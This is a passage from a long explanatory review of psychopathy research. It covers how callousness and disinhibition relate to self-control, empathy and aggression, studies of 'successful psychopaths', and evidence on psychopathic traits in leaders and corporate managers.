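| Switching between rules | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| Working memory | 0.27 | −0.05 | −0.34 |

These figures come from studies that used the TriPM or the PPI, whose three parts the researchers matched to the three traits. When they sorted the traits from every instrument into two broad groups, the overall d was −0.25 for lifestyle and antisocial traits and −0.06 for interpersonal and affective traits. The second group mixes callousness with boldness, so the separate figures for meanness are more useful here.

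Even the effect of disinhibition is small. If you randomly picked one person high in disinhibition and one low in it, the less disinhibited person would do better about 58 per cent of the time. For meanness, the figure would be 51 per cent.

Mean people tend to be disinhibited, so we would expect them to do slightly worse on these tests even if meanness made no difference. The two traits correlate at 0.49, so the expected d is about −0.14 (0.49 × −0.29). The actual d is −0.05, so mean people may do a little better than their disinhibition would suggest. But the margin of error, from −0.26 to 0.15, is too wide for us to be sure.

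Studies using the PCL-R and similar checklists find poorer self-control in callous people than questionnaire studies do. In the checklist studies, the overall d was −0.18 for Factor 1 and −0.23 for Factor 2, and people high on Factor 1 did significantly worse at planning (−0.39) and working memory (−0.15). Overlap between the two factors explains part of this. If they correlate at 0.5, Factor 2's effect on planning (−0.52) would by itself produce a d of about −0.26 for Factor 1, which leaves some of the −0.39 unexplained. However, the −0.39 comes from only three studies, and the planning studies showed signs of publication bias. Questionnaires therefore support the claim that interpersonal and affective traits involve no deficit better than ratings of offenders do.

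The researchers also left out tests that involved strong emotions, rewards or punishments. Someone who can resist pressing a button in a quiet laboratory may still lash out when a stranger insults him.

### Concern for others and awareness of feelings

If callousness and disinhibition are different traits, a lack of concern for others should be related mainly to callousness. *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) combined 72 articles covering 15,016 adults. The studies used a standard empathy questionnaire, a questionnaire about awareness of one's own emotions, or both. The table shows the empathy results for the TriPM, each based on five or six samples.

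| | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for people who are suffering | −0.14 | −0.62 | −0.17 |
| Taking other people's perspective | −0.04 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Feeling distressed by others' suffering | −0.54 | −0.12 | 0.09 |

Disinhibited people reported slightly less concern than average, but their tendency to also be mean more than accounts for this. If meanness and disinhibition correlate at 0.49, the standardised weights for predicting concern are about −0.71 for meanness and +0.18 for disinhibition. Of two equally mean people, the more impulsive one would therefore tend to report slightly *more* concern. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* used a different empathy questionnaire and also found that affective empathy had a significantly lower correlation with meanness than with disinhibition.

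The −0.62 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two questionnaires include some nearly identical questions. People who say on the TriPM that others' pain doesn't bother them are unlikely to describe themselves as very concerned for others. When trained raters scored psychopathy instead, self-reported concern was essentially unrelated to either Factor 1 (−0.02) or Factor 2 (0.02) of the checklist. There were only six such samples, and offenders have good reasons to present themselves as caring. Still, the clear split between meanness and disinhibition depends heavily on self-report.

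A much larger meta-analysis, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022), examined antisocial behaviour separately from psychopathy. It covered 477 records and 142,692 people. Antisocial groups had a moderate deficit in cognitive empathy (−0.43, on a scale much like Cohen's d) and only a small one in affective empathy (−0.11). Many antisocial people may therefore care about others roughly as much as most people do, but understand them less well. In psychopathy, by contrast, both this meta-analysis and Burghart and Mier's found the largest deficit in concern for others.

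Mean people also reported taking others' perspective less often, but a questionnaire about habits doesn't measure ability. Burghart and Mier describe an experiment in which psychopathic offenders recognised social blunders as well as a comparison group did, but were worse at understanding how the people involved felt. In another experiment, researchers showed 22 parolees pictures of people in pain and told them to try to feel concern. Activity rose in brain areas associated with affective empathy, even among parolees with high PCL-R scores. Some callous people may therefore be able to feel concern but rarely feel it unprompted. However, the study was very small, and this brain activity doesn't prove that anyone felt concern.

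Some people who seem callous may have alexithymia, or trouble recognising their own emotions. The Max Planck Society's *Psychopaths* explains that people with alexithymia may experience emotional tension only as physical discomfort, and asks whether alexithymia accounts for some of the emotional deficits in psychopathy.

In Burghart and Mier's analysis, alexithymia (difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings) correlated at 0.21 with psychopathy as a whole. On a questionnaire with separate scales for primary and secondary psychopathy, it correlated at 0.28 with the primary (callous) scale and at 0.43 with the secondary (anxious and antisocial) one. This complicates the idea that emotional deficits are part of callousness while poor control is part of disinhibition. An impulsive person with alexithymia may seem as cold as someone who feels nothing for other people.

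### Callous teenagers with few conduct problems

Eisenbarth, Demetriou and colleagues (2016), in *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates*, studied 2,038 pupils in Cyprus, mostly aged 15 to 18. The pupils filled in questionnaires twice, a year apart, including one with 24 statements about callous-unemotional traits and one listing 15 symptoms of conduct disorder, such as vandalism, bullying and stealing. The researchers sorted the pupils into five groups using a statistical method that identifies people with similar scores.

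| Group | Pupils | Callous-unemotional traits (maximum 72) | Conduct symptoms (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on both | 1,537 | 20 | 2 |
| Callous only | 180 | 34 | 3 |
| Conduct problems only | 96 | 23 | 10 |
| High on both | 114 | 36 | 17 |
| Rising on both | 111 | From 25 to 36 | From 4 to 20 |

So 294 pupils were highly callous in both years, and 180 of them (61 per cent) reported few conduct problems. The "rising" group had also become callous by the second survey, and including them lowers the share to 180 out of 405, or 44 per cent. Both shares are much higher than the 17 per cent in the earlier illustration, partly because most teenagers have few conduct problems, whereas only about half are below average in impulsiveness.

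The next table compares four of the groups on other measures. Reactive aggression means hitting back or shouting in response to a threat or provocation. Planned aggression means using aggression to get something, for example starting a fight to show who is in charge.

| | Low on both | Callous only | Conduct problems only | High on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (maximum 18) | 5.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
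| Reactive aggression (maximum 22) | 7.7 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 13.1 |
| Planned aggression (maximum 24) | 1.6 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| Impulsivity (maximum 10) | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 7.8 |

The callous-only pupils were not significantly more impulsive or more prone to reactive aggression than ordinary pupils. They were clearly less anxious than the two groups with lasting conduct problems. Whether they were also less anxious than ordinary pupils is uncertain, because the paper reports a significant difference in its text but not in its table.

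The callous-only pupils reported nearly twice as much planned aggression as ordinary pupils, a significant difference. The researchers describe the group as at low risk of aggression, which is fair in comparison with the pupils high on both traits, but their callousness was not entirely harmless. The callous-only pupils also said they were less obedient than ordinary pupils, so obedience doesn't explain their good behaviour.

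Eisenbarth and colleagues suggest that callous traits without conduct problems may protect teenagers from anxiety and other difficulties. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because they defined the callous-only group partly by its good behaviour. Teenagers who rarely bully or steal are likely to be less aggressive for many reasons, which may not include callousness.

Callous pupils might also have lied about their conduct, but they admitted to caring little about other people, so they were probably not just trying to make a good impression. A more serious limitation is that the study lasted only a year. In that time the "rising" group went from few conduct problems to more than any other group, and some of the callous-only pupils may have done the same later.

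### Which harms follow callousness, and which follow disinhibition?

Disinhibition seems to do more harm than meanness to the people who have it. Among the Brazilian adults, Carvalho and colleagues found that disinhibition predicted every kind of symptom they measured, including distress and fear, while meanness predicted none. But in the Dunedin study meanness predicted later alcohol dependence, so a callous person with good self-control may still develop such problems.

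Economic games can measure how people treat others when money is at stake. In a dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the split. In an ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. A callous but careful player should keep nearly everything in the first game and make a decent offer in the second, while a callous and reckless player may be greedy in both.

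*Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of economic games, found that people with higher levels of psychopathy cooperated less but took the other player's ability to retaliate into account about as much as others did. This counts somewhat against the idea that psychopathic people generally ignore consequences. It also doesn't fit especially well with the idea that they are purely calculating, because someone with no concern for fairness should respond more than others to the threat of retaliation. Whether psychopathic people ended up with more money depended on the game. The analysis doesn't separate callousness from disinhibition, so a mixture of careful and reckless players could explain why the average response to retaliation was ordinary.

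West and colleagues tried to separate the traits' contributions to sexual aggression, meaning any method of obtaining sexual activity from someone who does not or cannot consent. They pooled 117 samples with 41,009 participants, on average 86 per cent male, and found that sexual aggression correlated 0.30 with psychopathy as a whole. The association varied by offence. Psychopathy was not significantly related to child molestation (−0.08), and the estimate for rape (0.18) was too imprecise to rule out zero.

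Only two of the studies had measured the three traits directly, so the researchers estimated how much of each trait the various psychopathy tests contain. By their calculation, the PCL-R is 32 per cent boldness, 36 per cent meanness and 32 per cent disinhibition, while another common questionnaire is 22 per cent boldness, 45 per cent meanness and 34 per cent disinhibition. They then checked whether tests with more of a trait had higher correlations with sexual aggression:

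- For each extra 10 percentage points of meanness in a test, the correlation was about 0.05 higher.
- For each extra 10 points of disinhibition, it was about 0.03 higher.
- For each extra 10 points of boldness, it was about 0.03 lower.

This suggests that both callousness and disinhibition contribute to sexual aggression, but the evidence is indirect. When the researchers excluded studies of child molestation, the results for disinhibition and boldness remained statistically significant, but the result for meanness did not. The three results are also not independent, because the percentages add up to 100, so a test with less boldness must contain more of at least one other trait.

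The analysis is also limited because it compares tests rather than people. Researchers often give the PCL-R to prisoners and questionnaires to students, and these groups differ in many ways besides which test they took. To find out whether callous men with good self-control are more likely than others to commit sexual offences, researchers would need to measure both traits in the same men.

The evidence on planned aggression is easier to interpret, although it comes from teenagers. In the Cypriot study, callous pupils scored higher for planned aggression than pupils with average callousness, whether or not they had conduct problems. The difference was 3.8 points among pupils with conduct problems (9.6 against 5.8) and 1.4 points among those without. Reactive aggression was more closely associated with conduct problems.

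### Callous, controlled or Machiavellian?

A callous person with good self-control would rarely reach the PCL-R's cut-off for psychopathy or clearly satisfy Patrick's rule for the triarchic model. "Machiavellian" seems to describe such a person better than "psychopathic". The psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis introduced Machiavellianism as a personality trait in 1970, with a questionnaire based partly on Machiavelli's writings. In theory, Machiavellian people plan ahead, protect their reputations and exploit others when they can benefit.

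The usual Machiavellianism questionnaires don't measure the combination of callousness and good self-control very well, so researchers can't find people with both simply by picking high scorers. The questionnaires have many items on cynicism and manipulation but few on patience or planning, and high scorers often have some trouble with self-control. Machiavellianism scores also overlap heavily with psychopathy scores.

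Callousness also differs in substance from Machiavellianism, since it is a lack of concern for others and Machiavellianism is a way of dealing with them. An accountant who feels nothing when a colleague's husband dies, but offers condolences because it is expected, is callous and controlled without manipulating anyone. A political fixer who deceives rivals for a living may be thoroughly Machiavellian at work and still be deeply attached to his friends and children.

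The Cypriot pupils offer a little evidence on how often callous, well-behaved people are also manipulative. Their narcissism questionnaire included statements about manipulation, such as acting charming to get things. The callous-only pupils scored 0.20 standard deviations above average on it, compared with 0.82 for those who also had conduct problems. The callous-only pupils were also no more eager to be popular than ordinary pupils. Many of them may have been indifferent to other people without being manipulative, though the narcissism scale was not designed to measure Machiavellianism. For adults, reporting callousness, self-control and manipulation separately is more informative than choosing between the two labels.

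## What is a successful psychopath, and what could explain one?

Psychologists use the term "successful psychopath" for several kinds of people, including callous people with good self-control, because researchers disagree about what counts as success. Some count anyone who has marked psychopathic traits but no criminal convictions. Others look for a reasonably normal life, with a lasting relationship or a place at university, and others look for money and status.

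A person can meet one of these standards and not the rest. A man who has never had a job and lives off his girlfriends may have no convictions, and a respected surgeon may have two for assault. Smith, Watts and Lilienfeld (2014), in *On the trail of the elusive successful psychopath*, ask whether success in one part of life is enough. Avoiding conviction is the easiest standard to check, but it is an odd measure of success. Gao and Raine (2010), in *Successful and Unsuccessful Psychopaths*, describe psychopathic serial killers as "semi-successful" because some escape the police for a long time.

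Some researchers think the term "successful psychopath" contradicts itself. They argue that psychopathy is a disorder and that a disorder must impair several parts of a person's life, so someone whose life is going well doesn't have one. Smith and colleagues reply that people with bipolar disorder sometimes have remarkable careers in art, music or science. This shows that a disorder doesn't rule out all success, but people with bipolar disorder usually have serious trouble elsewhere in their lives, and a successful psychopath might not. The objection is only about the label, since a callous, deceitful person who prospers is just as interesting under another name.

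### Who answers the advertisement?

The psychologist Cathy Widom was one of the first to look for psychopathic people outside institutions. In *Methodology for Studying Noninstitutionalized Psychopaths* (Widom, 1977), she describes advertising in a Boston counterculture newspaper for carefree, aggressive charmers who acted irresponsibly on impulse but were "good at handling people and at looking after number one". Twenty-three men and five women replied.

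According to Gao and Raine, 64 per cent of Widom's participants had adult arrest records but only 18 per cent had adult convictions. About a fifth had been psychiatric inpatients. A few were business managers or investment bankers, but most came from the lower social classes. So most were successful in the sense of avoiding conviction, but few in the sense of having high status. The advertisement also specified impulsive people, so we can't tell from the replies whether psychopathic people who avoid conviction are usually impulsive.

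Similar advertisements attracted very different groups. Widom and a colleague advertised again in Bloomington, Indiana, and recruited 40 people with more education and fewer arrests than the first group. Unlike psychopathic prisoners, these participants had no unusual difficulty waiting for a reward. But in 1994 two other researchers used Widom's advertisements, and 93 per cent of their participants had been incarcerated.

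University students may have arrest records too. Gao and Raine describe a 1983 study that compared eight medical students, selected as "adaptive sociopaths", with eight people of similar age, background and intelligence. Seven of the students said they had been arrested at some time, compared with two of the other group. The students were also more impulsive, but they reported no more antisocial behaviour as adults. The researchers suggested that the prospect of a medical career restrained them. The evidence for this is weak because the study was so small and the questionnaire used to select the students measures callousness badly.

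In *The search for the successful psychopath* (2010), Mullins-Sweatt, Glover and colleagues asked attorneys, professors of clinical psychology and psychologists with an interest in law to describe someone they knew who was both psychopathic and successful. According to PsyPost's *Is the successful psychopath a myth or reality*, 146 people were surveyed and three-quarters of them named colleagues.

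The three professions gave similar descriptions of successful psychopaths. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the people described matched the usual picture of a psychopath except in conscientiousness. They lacked the usual irresponsibility and impulsivity, and they scored high on competence, order, achievement striving and self-discipline.

The question may have produced some of this result. People asked to think of someone successful will usually think of someone hard-working, whether or not that person is psychopathic. The respondents probably saw most of these people only at work, so they may have missed reckless behaviour at home. The researchers also compared the descriptions with a general picture of psychopathy. It would have been fairer to compare them with descriptions of unsuccessful people known to the same respondents. Still, people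 with relevant training seem to recognise the combination of callousness and self-discipline.

### Rival explanations

*The Development and Validation of the Successful Psychopathy Scale* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) summarises three explanations of successful psychopathy that the psychologists Jason Hall and Stephen Benning set out in 2006. Gao and Raine later proposed a biological explanation.

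| Explanation | How successful psychopaths differ from unsuccessful ones | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| A milder form | They have less of every psychopathic trait | The same deficits as in prisoners, but smaller |
| The full condition, offset | They are just as psychopathic but have advantages such as intelligence, a good upbringing or self-control | These advantages prevent more crime among psychopathic people than among others |
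| A different mixture | They are bolder and less disinhibited | Different profiles of traits, even when total scores are equal |
| Gao and Raine's account | Their brains and bodily stress responses work normally or better | Good self-control and normal stress reactions, with the usual lack of affective empathy |

Studies of students provide some support for the idea that successful psychopaths have a milder form of psychopathy. In one study of 101 students, those with more psychopathic traits did worse at a gambling task in which the tempting choices lose money in the long run. Gao and Raine conclude that such students have deficits like those of psychopathic prisoners, though perhaps less severe. However, most researchers who studied students never checked their criminal records, so some of the students with deficits may have had convictions. Smith and colleagues also suggest that moderate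 fearlessness may help a person while extreme fearlessness does harm, but they know of no good evidence for this.

The Victorian explorer Richard Burton is a favourite example of someone whose fortunate background may have offset his psychopathic traits. He was fearless, charismatic and fond of telling false stories about his life, and he was eventually knighted. Smith and colleagues cite writers who thought he might have used the same talents for crime if his father had been a London butcher instead of an army colonel. Nobody can know what Burton would have done in another family.

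A proper test would measure whether an advantage such as self-control has a larger effect in psychopathic people than in others. If self-control keeps everyone out of trouble to the same extent, then self-controlled psychopaths avoid prison for the same reason as other self-controlled people, and their success needs no separate explanation.

Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues have done the most to develop the idea that successful psychopaths have a different mixture of psychopathic traits. But in *Successful Psychopathy*, Lilienfeld, Watts and Smith (2015) cautioned that there was so far minimal rigorous evidence linking psychopathic traits to success at work or in dealing with other people.

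In Gao and Raine's account, bodily reactions work as warnings. A person whose heart speeds up before a risky choice may back away from it, while someone without that reaction takes the risk and gets caught. Successful psychopaths, in their model, still have these warnings. They also plan well and understand other people's feelings without sharing them, so they should prefer fraud and manipulation to violence. Gao and Raine call the model very preliminary, and parts of it are hard to reconcile. For example, they credit successful psychopaths with superior executive functions but list poor self-regulation among the problems that successful and unsuccessful psychopaths share.

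The explanations overlap, and one person can fit all three. Clara, a hypothetical person, is extremely callous, charming and bold, but also patient and law-abiding. If she gets full marks on the eight Factor 1 items of the PCL-R and zero on everything else, she scores 16 out of 40 and looks like a mild case. On the TriPM, she has a different mixture of traits from most prisoners. A psychologist who thinks psychopathy consists entirely of callousness would say that she has the full condition, offset by self-control. All three descriptions are accurate. They differ because some definitions of psychopathy include poor self-control and others don't.

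The disagreement about fear is more factual. The triarchic model links boldness to weak reactions to threats, so if successful psychopaths are unusually bold, they should react weakly to stress. Gao and Raine instead expect them to react normally or even strongly.

### Stress reactions in men without convictions

Most later writers rely on the comparison in *Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths* (Ishikawa et al., 2001). The researchers recruited people from temporary employment agencies, where they expected psychopathic traits to be fairly common, and scored them on the PCL-R. According to official records, 13 of the high scorers had no convictions and 16 had at least one. The controls were 26 people who were not psychopathic.

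The researchers measured heart reactions during an emotionally stressful task. They also gave a card-sorting test, in which people must work out a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Compared with the controls, the convicted psychopaths had weaker heart reactions and sorted cards worse, while the unconvicted psychopaths had stronger heart reactions and sorted cards better.

If successful psychopathy were only a milder form of psychopathy, the unconvicted group should have fallen between the controls and the convicted group. Their strong heart reactions also count against the idea that they escaped conviction through unusual fearlessness. The study gives little support to the idea that intelligence or upbringing protected them, because the groups had similar IQs and the unconvicted psychopaths were the most likely to have had a parent absent in childhood. The results fit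 Gao and Raine's account best, but the study is hardly an independent test of that account, which was partly built on it, and Raine was one of Ishikawa's co-authors.

The groups were also very small, with 13 people in one and 16 in the other, so a difference has to be at least about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. In Burghart and colleagues' meta-analysis of executive functions, highly disinhibited people did only 0.29 standard deviations worse than others. If the true difference between convicted and unconvicted psychopaths is about that size, any significant result from a study this small will exaggerate it more than twofold.

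Luck should have made the convicted and unconvicted groups look more alike. If each crime carries a one-in-ten chance of conviction, about a third of people who commit ten crimes will have no convictions, however badly they plan. The clear difference between such small groups is therefore surprising. Because the researchers tested people after the convictions, we can't tell from the results whether poor executive functioning led to conviction or whether conviction and its consequences worsened executive functioning.

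Several later findings that seem to confirm the original result come from the same participants. In brain scans, the convicted psychopaths had less grey matter in the prefrontal cortex and a smaller amygdala than controls, while the unconvicted psychopaths showed neither difference. If the original groups were unusual by chance, these results may reflect that too.

Gao and colleagues recruited a new sample of 23 unconvicted psychopaths, 22 convicted ones and 23 controls. Only the convicted group had a reduced P3, a brain wave that also tends to be smaller in impulsive people. Iria and Barbosa found that 16 non-criminal and 22 criminal psychopaths were equally bad at recognising fear in faces. Together these results suggest that psychopathic people who avoid conviction may share an emotional deficit with those who don't, but have better attention and control. This hypothesis is reasonable,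 but it rests on a handful of small studies.

### Grey matter in couples and students

Lasko, Chester and colleagues (2019) suggested in *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* that some psychopathic people develop extra self-control to compensate for their antisocial impulses. The team used brain scans to measure grey matter density in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the side of the frontal lobe that helps people hold back impulses and regulate emotion.

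The first study covered 80 adults in exclusive relationships that had lasted at least six months. More psychopathic people had slightly denser grey matter, but the correlations (0.15 on the left side of the brain and 0.17 on the right) were not statistically significant. The second study covered 64 undergraduates and measured primary and secondary psychopathy separately. After adjustment for sex, primary psychopathy correlated at 0.40 with density on the left and 0.27 on the right. The correlations for secondary psychopathy, 0.21 and 0.12, were not significant. When the researchers pooled the two studies, using the primary scale for the students, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.22.

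A six-month relationship or a place on an introductory psychology course is a very low standard of success. The studies had no comparison group of convicted people, so they can't show what separates successful from unsuccessful psychopaths. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know whether denser grey matter affected anyone's behaviour, that the questionnaire in the first study was unreliable, and that neither study measured boldness.

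Even a solid correlation would not show that people had developed extra self-control to compensate. Suppose self-control and psychopathic traits are unrelated in the population, but people succeed only if their self-control is strong enough for their level of psychopathic traits. The successful group will then lack psychopathic people with poor self-control, so its more psychopathic members will tend to have better self-control, even though nobody's self-control has changed. If the two traits matter equally for success and nine people in ten succeed, the correlation among the successful will be about 0.17, much like those in the first study.

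### Young offenders over seven years

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether self-control grows. *What makes a "successful" psychopath?* (Lasko and Chester, 2021) did this with seven years of data on 1,354 adolescent offenders. Those with more psychopathic traits at the start gained impulse control faster, especially if they went on to reoffend less.

This is better evidence than the brain scans, but it also uses "success" in a special sense. Courts had already found all these teenagers responsible for offences, so the successful ones were those who committed fewer new offences. Such people may develop self-control faster than their more prosocial peers but still have less of it, the researchers explain in PsyPost's *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates successful from unsuccessful psychopaths* (2021). Ishikawa's unconvicted psychopaths,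 by contrast, outperformed the controls.

Some of the faster growth may be a statistical effect, regression to the mean. Psychopathy scores usually reflect impulsiveness, so the most psychopathic teenagers probably began with low impulse control, and some of them may have been first measured when theirs was temporarily worse than usual. Suppose a group picked for poor impulse control starts one standard deviation below average, and first and last scores correlate at 0.5. We would expect the group to finish half a standard deviation below average, even without any compensation. This effect would not by itself explain why those who reoffended less improved more. Better self-control may have reduced reoffending, but staying out of trouble may also make it easier to learn self-control.

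Lasko and Chester noted that the 2010 survey of professionals had also pointed to conscientiousness. Young, a staff writer for the British Psychological Society, reports that they expected their findings to apply to various forms of success, which may be too hopeful. A teenager who stops stealing and a lawyer who becomes a partner may both have good self-control, but so do most non-psychopathic people who do these things.

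A cross-sectional study of 1,330 teenagers from the same project comes closer to testing whether self-control offsets psychopathic traits. PsyPost's *Psychopathic personality and weak impulse control pair up* reports that psychopathic traits and weak impulse control, measured with a colour-naming test, combined to predict property crime. This fits the idea that self-control matters more for psychopathic people, at least for property crime. Eisenbarth and colleagues similarly suggest that emotional and behavioural control may have put their callous but well-behaved pupils on a path to successful psychopathy.

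### Boldness or self-control?

One explanation is that successful psychopaths have a different mixture of traits, with high boldness and low disinhibition, but the evidence is better for one of these than for the other. *Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning* compared prisoners with people outside prison who had similar total scores on the TriPM. The prisoners were more disinhibited and less bold, as this explanation predicts.

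But matching the groups on total score helped produce this result. If two groups have the same total and one is higher on disinhibition, that group has to be lower on boldness or meanness. The boldness difference is therefore weak evidence that boldness keeps people out of prison. The groups also differed in age and education.

In Knowable Magazine's *The psychopathic path to success*, Christopher Patrick argues that boldness may explain why some people high in meanness or disinhibition don't get into trouble. Bold people find it easier to charm and use others, and seem capable at first even if they later prove untrustworthy. The same article describes a survey of more than 1,000 students in which meanness and disinhibition accounted for antisocial behaviour and boldness was largely irrelevant.

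These claims are compatible because people can avoid punishment without behaving well. Bolder people in the Dunedin study admitted to more kinds of crime but had no more convictions, which is roughly what we would expect from Patrick's argument. Low disinhibition is the better-supported explanation of why some callous people commit fewer crimes. Boldness might instead help those who do commit crimes avoid punishment.

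### The Successful Psychopathy Scale

Louise Wallace told Knowable Magazine that research on successful psychopathy was "almost like fumbling in the dark" without its own measure. To build one, Wallace and colleagues wrote 100 statements, asked 16 experts to judge 36 of them, tested all 100 on about 400 British adults and kept 54. They then gave the finished scale to about 300 more adults. The table shows the scale's six parts and how each correlated with socioeconomic status. That status combined income, education and employment, which 230 people reported.

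| Part of the scale | Statements | Typical content | Correlation with socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callous-unemotional traits | 12 | Not caring how others feel | 0.08 |
| Social potency | 12 | Being good with people and able to persuade them | 0.14 |
| Confidence | 8 | Being productive, skilled and successful | 0.26 |
| Decisiveness | 9 | Enjoying risks and split-second decisions | 0.16 |
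| Stress immunity | 8 | Relaxing easily and recovering quickly | 0.17 |
| Manipulation | 5 | Doing almost anything to get one's way | 0.10 |

The scale builds some success into its definition of successful psychopathy. The researchers avoided statements about particular kinds of success, but two of the confidence statements are "I am successful in life" and "I feel I have achieved a lot", and agreeing with them raises a person's score for successful psychopathy. The total score correlated at 0.20 with socioeconomic status. The researchers treat this as evidence that the scale predicts success, but some of the correlation may reflect successful people saying that they are successful.

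Callousness seems to contribute little. Its correlation of 0.08 was not statistically significant, while the TriPM's boldness scale, which has no statement about being successful in life, had as high a correlation as the whole new scale (0.20). Most of the older psychopathy measures' correlations with status were close to zero, and disinhibition was the only trait with a significant negative one (−0.13). Wallace and colleagues nevertheless describe these measures as negatively related to status, in contrast to their own scale.

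A person can get a high total without being callous. If the parts are simply added up, someone one standard deviation below average on callousness and manipulation but two above on the other four parts would score 46 points above the average, or roughly two standard deviations. Such a person is considerate, fairly honest and very sure of himself, and few psychologists would call him a psychopath of any kind.

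The researchers think their results support a different mixture, in which confidence and calm allow callous people to do well. But they chose that mixture when they wrote the statements. To test the idea, they would have to check whether confidence helps callous people more than it helps others, but they report only simple correlations. In their sample, people who were more callous valued status and wealth more (a correlation of 0.37) but were less likely to expect success (−0.24).

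## Do people with psychopathic traits succeed at work and in politics?

People with psychopathic traits are slightly more likely than others to become leaders, but they tend to be slightly less effective once they do. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled 92 samples and found that psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader and a weak negative correlation with being an effective one. They also found a moderate negative correlation with "transformational" leadership, which means inspiring followers and helping them develop.

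A total score can correlate weakly with an outcome even when some of its parts correlate more strongly. In the earlier example, the total adds up boldness, meanness and disinhibition and has a standard deviation of 2, so its correlation with any outcome is the sum of the three traits' correlations divided by 2. If boldness correlates at 0.20 with becoming a leader, meanness at zero and disinhibition at −0.10, the total correlates at only 0.05.

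Research on narcissism suggests that something like this may be happening. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissistic people are more likely to become leaders but no more effective once they do, and that their extraversion explains why they get the job. Boldness also overlaps heavily with extraversion.

Landay and colleagues also found small curved relationships, which suggest that a moderate level of psychopathic traits may be best for a leader. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms credit this to boldness, which may help leaders make hard decisions when others are afraid. That is a reasonable guess, but a curve in the total score can't show which trait is responsible.

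The results also differed by sex. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and were rated slightly more effective, while women with such tendencies got worse ratings and were about as likely as other women to become leaders. Harms told Iowa State University (2018) that men are "getting away with it". He may be right, but most of the studies relied on ratings from colleagues, bosses or the leaders themselves. It is hard to tell from such ratings whether people judged men and women by different standards or the men and women actually behaved differently.

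### Are a fifth of chief executives psychopaths?

The claim that one in five chief executives is a psychopath comes from a study of people who work in supply-chain management. In 2016 the Australian Psychological Society's press release *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says* announced that the forensic psychologist Nathan Brooks and two colleagues had found "clinically significant" psychopathic traits in 21 per cent of 261 supply-chain professionals. The Independent called them "corporate bosses", and City AM's *One in five chief executives are psychopaths, study says* called them chief executives. A British firm cited the figure in a job advertisement for a "Psychopathic New Business Media Sales Executive Superstar", according to Scientific American's *Psychopathic Tendencies Help Some People Succeed in Business*.

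The press release didn't name the test or the cut-off. It gave a range of 3 to 21 per cent for the upper levels of business, but the headlines used only the 21 per cent figure.

A journal later retracted a related review article by Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon. Fritzon told Retraction Watch (2018) that the article included a mistaken paraphrase of another student's dissertation. Because the retraction was about copied wording, it is not a reason to distrust the 21 per cent figure. A better reason is that the figure doesn't describe chief executives.

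*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) gives a more useful estimate, though it covers managers and professionals in general. Of 203 people whom seven American companies had picked for management training, eight (3.9 per cent) scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. With so few high scorers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 per cent. The sample included 21 chief executives and presidents of companies or divisions. Nine people scored 25 or more. The paper gives the posts of seven of them, and none of those seven was a chief executive or president.

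High scores seemed more common among these managers than in the general population. About 3 per cent of the managers reached the equivalent of the usual cut-off on a shorter version of the checklist, compared with 0.2 per cent of an American community sample. The comparison is rough because the researchers converted the managers' scores by simple multiplication and the companies were not chosen at random. The managers' average score was slightly lower than the community sample's.

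Psychopathic people may be over-represented in management, but Credé told Iowa State University that there is "simply no evidence" for the popular claim that they fill every executive suite.

### Good presenters, poor managers

Paul Babiak was a consultant to the seven companies and scored all 203 people himself, based on meetings, observation and conversations with their bosses, peers and subordinates. The companies also had anonymous ratings from five to ten colleagues for about 140 of the people, and most of this group also had a formal appraisal, usually by their boss. The table shows how these ratings correlated with the four facets of the PCL-R.

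| Rating | Interpersonal | Affective | Lifestyle | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Management style | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Being a team player | −0.71 | −0.66 | −0.58 | −0.52 |
| Boss's appraisal | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

Colleagues rated the more psychopathic managers as good communicators but bad managers and poor team players. When the researchers analysed all four facets of psychopathy together, the interpersonal facet (charm and deceit) predicted both the better ratings for presentation and the worse ones for responsibility and performance. The affective facet, which includes callousness, predicted none of the ratings in that analysis, although it had shown much the same pattern as the other facets when analysed separately.

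The facets are hard to separate in these data because the PCL-R items had an average correlation of 0.59 with each other. That may be partly because one person scored them all and formed a general impression of each manager. Babiak had also talked to the sort of people who supplied the ratings. A subordinate who complained about a manager could have both raised the manager's psychopathy score and lowered the teamwork rating.

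Selection for training may also have made psychopathic managers look more eloquent than they generally are. A manager who gets on badly with colleagues needs another strength, such as speaking well, to be invited. Selection could have produced the correlation in Lasko and Chester's study of couples in a similar way.

Psychopathy scores were unrelated to rank (a correlation of 0.02) and to whether the company saw someone as having high potential. Babiak and colleagues find this striking because high scorers received poor appraisals, and suggest that these managers made up for poor performance by presenting themselves well. This is plausible, but the appraisals were recent and rank depends on decisions made over many years. Some of these managers may have performed better earlier, or their bosses may have taken time to notice that they performed poorly.

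### US presidents

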